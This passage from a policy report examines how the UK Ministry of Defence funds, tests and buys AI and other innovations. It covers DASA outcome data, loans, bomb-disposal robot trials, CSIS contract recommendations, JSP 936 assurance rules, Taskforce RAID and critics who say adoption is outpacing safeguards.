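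| Gross value added after DASA funding, 2019–2023 | £974 million | Only 53 firms filed accounts full enough to calculate it |
| Jobs added after DASA funding, 2016–2023 | 1,842 | Change in headcount from the time of each firm's award |

Gross value added is, roughly, what a company pays its staff plus its operating surplus. Beauhurst counted all of it from the date of the award, whether or not it came from the DASA project. One of the largest contributors, TMD Technologies, has made microwave tubes since a management buyout in 1995 and sells over 90% of its output abroad, so it would have added a good deal of value even without DASA.

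The jobs figure has a similar weakness. In a separate analysis of 205 young firms, Beauhurst found that average growth rose from 0.91 employees a year in the three years before DASA funding to 1.55 in the three years after. Young companies that survive often start hiring faster anyway, and Beauhurst had no comparison group of similar firms without DASA money, so it did not claim that the funding caused the growth.

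Even a perfect measure of company growth would not show whether the armed forces had adopted a product. A company can win a DASA award for a bomb detector, sell none to the Army and still grow quickly by selling the same sensor to hospitals. It would count as a success in Beauhurst's figures despite the failure of pull-through. The Army could also adopt the detector without the inventor counting as a success, if a larger company bought the inventor and sold the detector itself. BAE Systems acquired Malloy Aeronautics, one of the DASA-funded firms, in 2024.

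The study does contain one possible case of pull-through. Oxford Space Systems won a £975,000 DASA contract in November 2018 and, in March 2025, a role in the MOD's Oberon satellite programme through Airbus. The second contract came more than six years after the first, and Beauhurst did not show that it used the technology from the first.

Beauhurst's data also count against one part of the suppliers' case. If the valley of death routinely killed companies, fewer of the 461 firms should have survived, but 423 of them (92%) were still active and based in Britain in March 2025, though many had received their awards quite recently, and DASA chose firms whose products also had civilian uses, which gives them another source of income. A company that cannot find a military buyer is more likely to drop the defence product than to close. It moves its engineers to other work, and the MOD loses the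 result of research it has paid for.

### Loans and the money already promised

The MOD has had a scheme, Defence Innovation Loans, for keeping companies going after a prototype. The loans went through DASA and then the credit committee of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Pollard told Parliament in April 2026 that the scheme had made four loans since 4 July 2024, worth £3,330,683 in total, the largest about £1.25 million. The total is less than 1% of one year's budget for UKDI. By October 2026 the loans were being paused while officials built a new service, according to Hussain.

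In a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Equipment* (2026), Pollard said that £9 million of these loans had helped 11 firms raise another £29 million privately by October 2025. But firms have to repay the loans, normally out of sales, so they suit a company whose customer is late much better than one with no customer.

UKDI could in theory be the missing buyer, but part of its £400 million a year is already committed. In the summer of 2026, techUK understood that existing commitments came to around £200 million, a figure the investment plan left out. If that is an annual amount, only half the budget is left for new work. How much this matters depends on whether the committed money is for orders of products from earlier competitions, which would be pull-through, or for more rounds of prototypes, which would add to the number waiting for a buyer.

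UKDI's spending on drones suggests that small firms do well when the forces are in a hurry. The recipients of the £142 million that UKDI announced in December 2025 included 20 small and medium-sized firms, 11 "micro" firms and two academic institutions, Rozouvan reported for Janes in *UKDI to invest GBP142 million in unmanned systems*. This supports the suppliers' view that funded demand matters most, and shows that UKDI can sometimes supply it.

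### Robots and drones for bomb disposal

Bomb disposal ought to be an easy case for pull-through, since the need is plain and the Army has specialist units that can test the equipment. In or before 2024, the DAIC held a three-day hackathon in Dorset, where forty programmers in five teams used AI to make robot dogs do some of the work of bomb-disposal soldiers. DE&S's *Can robot dogs programmed with AI find hidden explosive devices?* lists the judges as representatives of the Army's specialists, the DAIC and DE&S, so both users and buyers attended. The judges gave prizes for qualities such as teamwork and practical application, but DE&S's account mentions no order.

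Dstl ran a four-day trial of more advanced machines, reported in February 2025. The robots climbed stairs, opened doors and disarmed bombs, and drones used AI to detect threats and people. ADS's *Dstl trials bomb disposal robots* names three industrial partners: L3Harris, Marlborough Communications and AeroVironment. *Robot dog deploying flame thrower*, in the Army's magazine Soldier, reports that the team converted one robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, into a bomb-disposal unit "for the duration of the trial". According to UK Defence Journal's *Robotic dogs uses lasers to help detect and defuse bombs*, the soldiers' feedback went into the next phase of Dstl's own investment in robotics, so the trial led to more research.

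The government announced a £21 million order for 50 T4 bomb-disposal robots in *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*. That order may well predate the Dstl trial, and no public record seems to link the trial or the hackathon to this or any other purchase. The AI versions have not yet reached a buyer, but the T4 order shows that somebody in the MOD has held a budget for such machines, so this example supports the suppliers' argument less than it first appears to.

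The most promising successor is a Dstl project that uses AI on small drones to find mines and other munitions. Dstl tested it over several weeks with 33 Engineer Regiment in Essex, using dozens of replica munitions on varied ground, and showed that it could quickly retrain the AI to recognise new threats. In Hussain's terms, the project has end users and may have a problem owner in Major Mark Fetters, who leads the Army's work on future equipment of this kind. Dstl's announcement, *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* (2026), promises further trials during 2026 to "guide the procurement of a deployable capability". It gives no budget or date for a purchase, and it omits how many of the munitions the system found and how many false alarms it raised, so an outsider cannot judge whether the Army should be buying it yet.

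### Prototypes that ought to stop

Some prototypes stall because they are not good enough or because nobody needs them. DASA existed to fund risky ideas, so if the forces had bought nearly all of them, it would have been choosing far too cautiously. The Defence Committee wanted officials to take calculated risks and learn from failures, which will mean ending many projects. Commercial failure is also common among AI companies. Soare told the inquiry that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups lasts four years, and most of those never depended on the MOD.

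Hussain is sympathetic to founders but blames some of them for having no buyer. A product pitched as AI for "the battlespace" may attract plenty of interest but no orders, because it does not fill a specific gap that a command has identified. Other companies find a willing buyer but then fail the security checks. A start-up needs a sponsor to apply for its staff's clearances, and founders and officials say the wait is six to twelve months once a sponsor has come forward.

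A command may also reasonably decide that a useful device matters less this year than ammunition or spare parts. To the company this looks the same as neglect, since it gets no money either way. To tell the two apart, the MOD would have to record whether each project ended because it failed a test, was a low priority, or produced a good result that no budget could take on. The suppliers' case depends on the last group being large, and nobody has published its size.

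Suppliers can accept most of this and still object to how companies find out that the MOD won't buy their prototypes. A firm that is turned down a month after its trial can move its engineers to other work or look for a customer abroad. If it hears nothing for eighteen months, it may spend its remaining cash waiting for an order the MOD was never going to place.

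## The case that AI needs its own contracts and tests

Even if a company finds a funded buyer and wins a contract within three months, the MOD may end up with AI that stops working or that nobody can repair. The fullest account of this problem is Di Cooke's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Cooke accepts that the recent reforms have made buying faster. But the MOD still puts software and AI through CADMID, the cycle it designed for physical equipment, and has no separate route for either.

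### What can go wrong after delivery

Dstl's mine-finding drones make a convenient example, although the failures described here are imaginary.

A machine-learning model learns from examples and becomes less accurate when conditions no longer resemble them. Suppose the Army buys the drones after they find 95 of 100 mines in a trial. Six months later an enemy changes the casing of its mines, and the drones find only 60. They still fly normally and give no warning, so somebody has to notice the fall, collect images of the new mines and retrain the model. Dstl showed in Essex that it could retrain its AI quickly, but according to CSIS, defence contracts too often treat this work as an optional extra.

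Retraining a model is much easier with its original training images and its weights, the numbers it has learned and uses to produce answers. The MOD's standard contract conditions, called DEFCONs, cover patents, designs and technical documents, but were not written with training data or weights in mind. If the supplier went bankrupt, the Army could own every drone and every manual and still be unable to retrain the software to recognise a new mine. CSIS recommends new clauses that would give the MOD specified rights to data and weights, and have a neutral third party keep copies. Suppliers of larger systems would also have to disclose whose models they built on and in which countries the computing takes place.

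A start-up's data and weights may be most of what it owns, so a founder who has to share them under those clauses might charge more or stay out of defence. CSIS recognises that existing terms can put small firms at a disadvantage and wants the MOD to review them, but it does not estimate what the extra rights would cost.

A buyer also has to judge whether the model works. A bidder might truthfully advertise mine-detection software that is right 95% of the time. If one patch of ground in a thousand contains a mine, and the software wrongly flags 5% of the safe patches, it will raise about fifty false alarms for every real mine. A commercial officer needs to know enough to ask what the false-alarm rate is and what kind of ground the company tested on. The Defence Committee found in 2025 that people with AI expertise had little influence on buying decisions.

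Cooke argues more convincingly about what may fail after a purchase than about why prototypes go unbought, because the brief names no British project that stalled over data rights or drift. The nearest evidence is in the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a review of how the department's organisations were managing AI. The organisations reported a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms" and for qualified staff to check AI systems. The review warned that without these, teams may duplicate each other's work, suppliers may become frustrated and users may not take up the tools. All the organisations named the shortage of qualified people as their most significant challenge.

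### JSP 936 and the tools that go with it

The Ministry of Defence's rules for AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal directive it issued in November 2024. The directive covers every defence project that includes AI. In outline, a project team has to do the following.

1. Rate the system's risk on a scale of five levels. An assessment of ethical risk determines who can approve the system, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*. Officials manage most risks locally, but a system that is novel, contentious or higher-risk may need a minister's approval.
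2. Define the conditions in which the system has to work.
3. Test it in those conditions, at their limits, and with inputs from outside them.
4. Monitor it in service "at an appropriate rate", and gather fresh evidence whenever somebody modifies the model.

Each part of the MOD, including Dstl and DE&S, has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who reports every year on how well that part follows the rules.

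On paper this deals with drift. It does less for data rights, because the directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. In the passage CSIS quotes, contracting conditions "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life, so an officer could consider such terms, leave them out and still comply. The Ministry of Defence also described the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that could not comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

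The DAIC has been supplying those tools. Its AI Assurance Framework contains a risk assessment method that matches the five levels, sets of questions for project teams, and a model card (a standard form for describing an AI system). The DAIC has also published a handbook for practitioners, organised around the life of an AI system. Burges Salmon recommends the handbook to suppliers as an indication of the evidence the MOD expects.

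The DAIC runs the AI Model Arena, which the MOD launched recently. The arena tests models in realistic missions, with varied and hostile inputs, rather than scoring them on a fixed set of questions. It is still a pilot without permanent funding. The DAIC and Commercial X, the MOD's fast-contracting team, have also produced a training package for buyers, "How to buy AI".

The DAIC has not yet published the minimum evidence it would accept at each of the five levels. A company can therefore learn that its product is high-risk but not which tests would satisfy the MOD. CSIS wants the DAIC to publish those thresholds, partly so that independent testing firms know what to offer.

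### What Dstl and DE&S would do

Most of the six recommendations in the CSIS brief build on something the MOD or another department has already started.

| CSIS recommendation | What exists already | Role for Dstl or DE&S |
|---|---|---|
| Train buyers in AI | "How to buy AI"; a Commercial X skills programme whose first recruits joined in March 2025 | DE&S would require the training for its commercial staff |
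| Agree a common vocabulary for comparing AI systems | Model cards, one for each system | None; the DAIC would lead |
| Make the AI Model Arena permanent | The pilot | Dstl would provide secure facilities and help to design tests; DE&S would see that programmes use the results |
| Write clauses for data, weights and supply chains | Terms for software and technical data | None; the MOD's central commercial staff would draft them |
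| Fund checks and retraining for the life of the contract | The monitoring duty in JSP 936 | DE&S would put the duty and the money into each contract |
| Develop a market of independent AI testers | A civilian certification scheme in preparation | None; the DAIC would set the defence standard |

Dstl's part is small and concerns testing rather than research. DE&S has more to do because it signs the contracts. But the brief gives several jobs to DE&S's Future Capability Group, which ministers moved into UKDI in 2025, and the recommendations don't give UKDI any task by name. This is a gap because UKDI is now responsible for prototypes between Dstl's research and the production contract. UKDI could ask for rights to data and model weights while several companies are still competing. The MOD will have much less bargaining power if it waits until only one company has a working product.

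### What the investment plan pays for

In the Defence Investment Plan's chapter on AI, the UK government confirmed the DAIC's lasting role but gave the centre no budget line of its own. The chapter names four investments, worth £300 million over four years.

- **Taskforce RAID** gets £100 million.
- **Project FRONTIER**, which provides decision-support software at every level of secrecy, shares £100 million with other supporting work.
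- **Land AI C2** gets £80 million for software that helps Army commanders to make decisions.
- **AI for underwater surveillance** gets £20 million, to process the large amounts of data that sensors collect.

The government's planned equipment spending on AI and autonomy is much larger, at about £3.6 billion over the same four years. Even if that total includes the whole £300 million, it is only about a twelfth. Most of the rest will presumably go on larger programmes, such as crewless ships and autonomous fighter jets. The people who buy those may not think of themselves as buying AI, which is why CSIS wants every procurement officer, not only the specialists, to have some AI training.

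### New routes for buying AI

The £900 million often quoted for the Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence framework is the most it could be worth over four years, according to UK Defence Journal's 2025 article *MOD sets out 900m framework for AI decision tools*. A framework is a list of approved suppliers from which the MOD can order without starting a new procurement each time. This one is the main route for ASGARD, the Army's project for AI-assisted targeting, and the MOD can reopen it to new suppliers.

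The Ministry of Defence (2026) award notice, published on 14 January, gives a ceiling of £180 million before VAT for the framework's core period. The larger figure may include extensions and later rounds. The MOD said the £180 million was not a commitment to spend, and recorded each of the 26 suppliers' contracts at a value of £1. Suppliers earn nothing from the framework until they receive an order. The MOD counted 14 small and medium-sized British firms among the winners, although the notice marks only 11 suppliers as small or medium-sized.

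Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) began in June 2026 and runs short AI sprints for the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the department's leaders to its staff, gave it four missions: combining intelligence from many sources, understanding the electromagnetic environment where an enemy is jamming signals, automating military planning, and operating swarms of drones. The UK government's summary of the investment plan calls the taskforce an "AI investment fund", so its budget is probably the protected fund that the Strategic Defence Review recommended. The budget averages £25 million a year across the four missions, which would pay for software and trials but not for many drones.

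The newest route is outside the MOD. On 2 December 2026 ministers announced a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, a British company with about 80 staff (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Arondite was one of the first two winners in a £180 million government-wide research procurement programme run by Sovereign AI, which backs British AI companies. It will extend Cobalt, its software for coordinating missions, so that the forces can change the AI models inside it without replacing the systems underneath. The project supports Taskforce RAID's work, and Arondite keeps the intellectual property it creates.

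Being able to change models would mean the MOD didn't depend on any one AI company. It would also mean more testing, because a new model can make different mistakes from the old one even when it scores better overall.

### Through the laboratory or round it?

These routes start from a military user and a product, whereas Dstl and DASA usually started from a problem and a research idea. When Arondite won the research contract, naval commandos and an airborne brigade were already using Cobalt, and the Royal Navy had agreed a multi-million-pound deal three weeks earlier to deploy the company's software across the UK Commando Force, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). Paying to improve something the forces already use avoids the valley of death, but it doesn't help a Dstl prototype that has no user.

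The Army's framework could bring research into service if a supplier on it had developed its software with Dstl or DASA money. But the award notice does not reserve any orders for such work, and a supplier with no link to MOD research has the same chance of winning one.

Taskforce RAID could do more for the MOD's own research. It includes scientists and can speed up existing projects, perhaps including prototypes from Dstl or the DAIC. The armed services set its priorities, so a successful project should have a user waiting. But the taskforce belongs to the Chief of the Defence Staff, while Dstl, UKDI and the teams that place production contracts belong to the National Armaments Director. A system that works after nine months will usually have to move from the Chief's organisation to the Director's before anyone can buy it in quantity. In their June letter, the department's leaders, including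 both of those officials, promised "a clear pipeline" for turning successful local experiments into tools for the whole department, which suggests the department did not already have one.

So far, the new routes mostly bypass the link between research and procurement. They may still get useful AI to the forces sooner, and commanders have little reason to care where it came from.

### Critics of speed

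Two articles in October 2026 argued that Britain is adopting military AI faster than it is building safeguards. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) called for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. They cited an American strike on a school during the war in Iran. An AI system reportedly picked the target, the data was allegedly out of date, and the people checking it missed the error. The allegations concern an American system, but a British one with old data and hurried checks could fail in the same way.

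They also worry about Britain's reliance on American technology, which some in Westminster fear Washington could switch off. The disclosure clause in the CSIS brief would at least show the MOD where it depends on foreign models, but it would not end that dependence. The MOD's leaders have promised to work with the US government on access to the most advanced American models.

In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) was concerned that secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards could erode human control. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, reports that ministers have given Taskforce RAID "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" and that the MOD has replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The MOD has not announced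 any exemption from JSP 936. The change of panel may matter more than the exemptions, because the old panel included people from civil society and some critics, whereas CSIS describes the new one as a group of specialists from industry and universities.

The Ministry of Defence's own review partly supports the critics. In October 2025 the ministry described its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage", and it had not finished turning the policy into advice for particular uses. The review relies on what each organisation reported about itself. It omits how many systems teams had assessed, how many were at each risk level and how many had failed, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the checks are.

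### Does assurance slow things down?

People who have to put AI into service often have the opposite worry. The Army told the same review that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic". For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) warned that AI may bring safety risks that are hard to quantify, and it could not yet prescribe a general way to resolve them. Each project therefore has to argue its own safety case, which can be slow. Computer Weekly reported that Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said assumptions about what AI can do go out of date every six months. At that pace, taking six months to approve each new model would mean the forces were always using an old one.

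The Ministry of Defence (MOD) replies that good assurance speeds up adoption. In its introduction to JSP 936, it wrote that the idea that ethics is a barrier to innovation "could not be further from the truth", because teams that consider ethics early can deal with problems before they cause delay. A year later it reported that the directive had given project teams more confidence to proceed. It also pointed out that poor assurance can lead the forces to use a system too early, while it is unsafe, or too late. The claim that assurance speeds up adoption is plausible, since a buyer who trusts the evidence has less reason to hesitate, and the risk levels should spare simple tools the heaviest checks. But the MOD gave no data on how long assurance takes or whether teams that follow JSP 936 get AI into service sooner.

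The European Defence Agency has warned that defence AI needs updating too often for every update to go through full approval. CSIS cites this warning and proposes a compromise in which the DAIC would publish criteria that separate routine updates from major ones. Retraining the mine-finding drones on pictures of a new casing, for use on the same kind of ground, would be routine and need only a short check. Using the same AI to choose targets for a weapon would need full approval. Even a routine update would need some testing, because learning to spot the new mines can make a model worse at finding the old ones.
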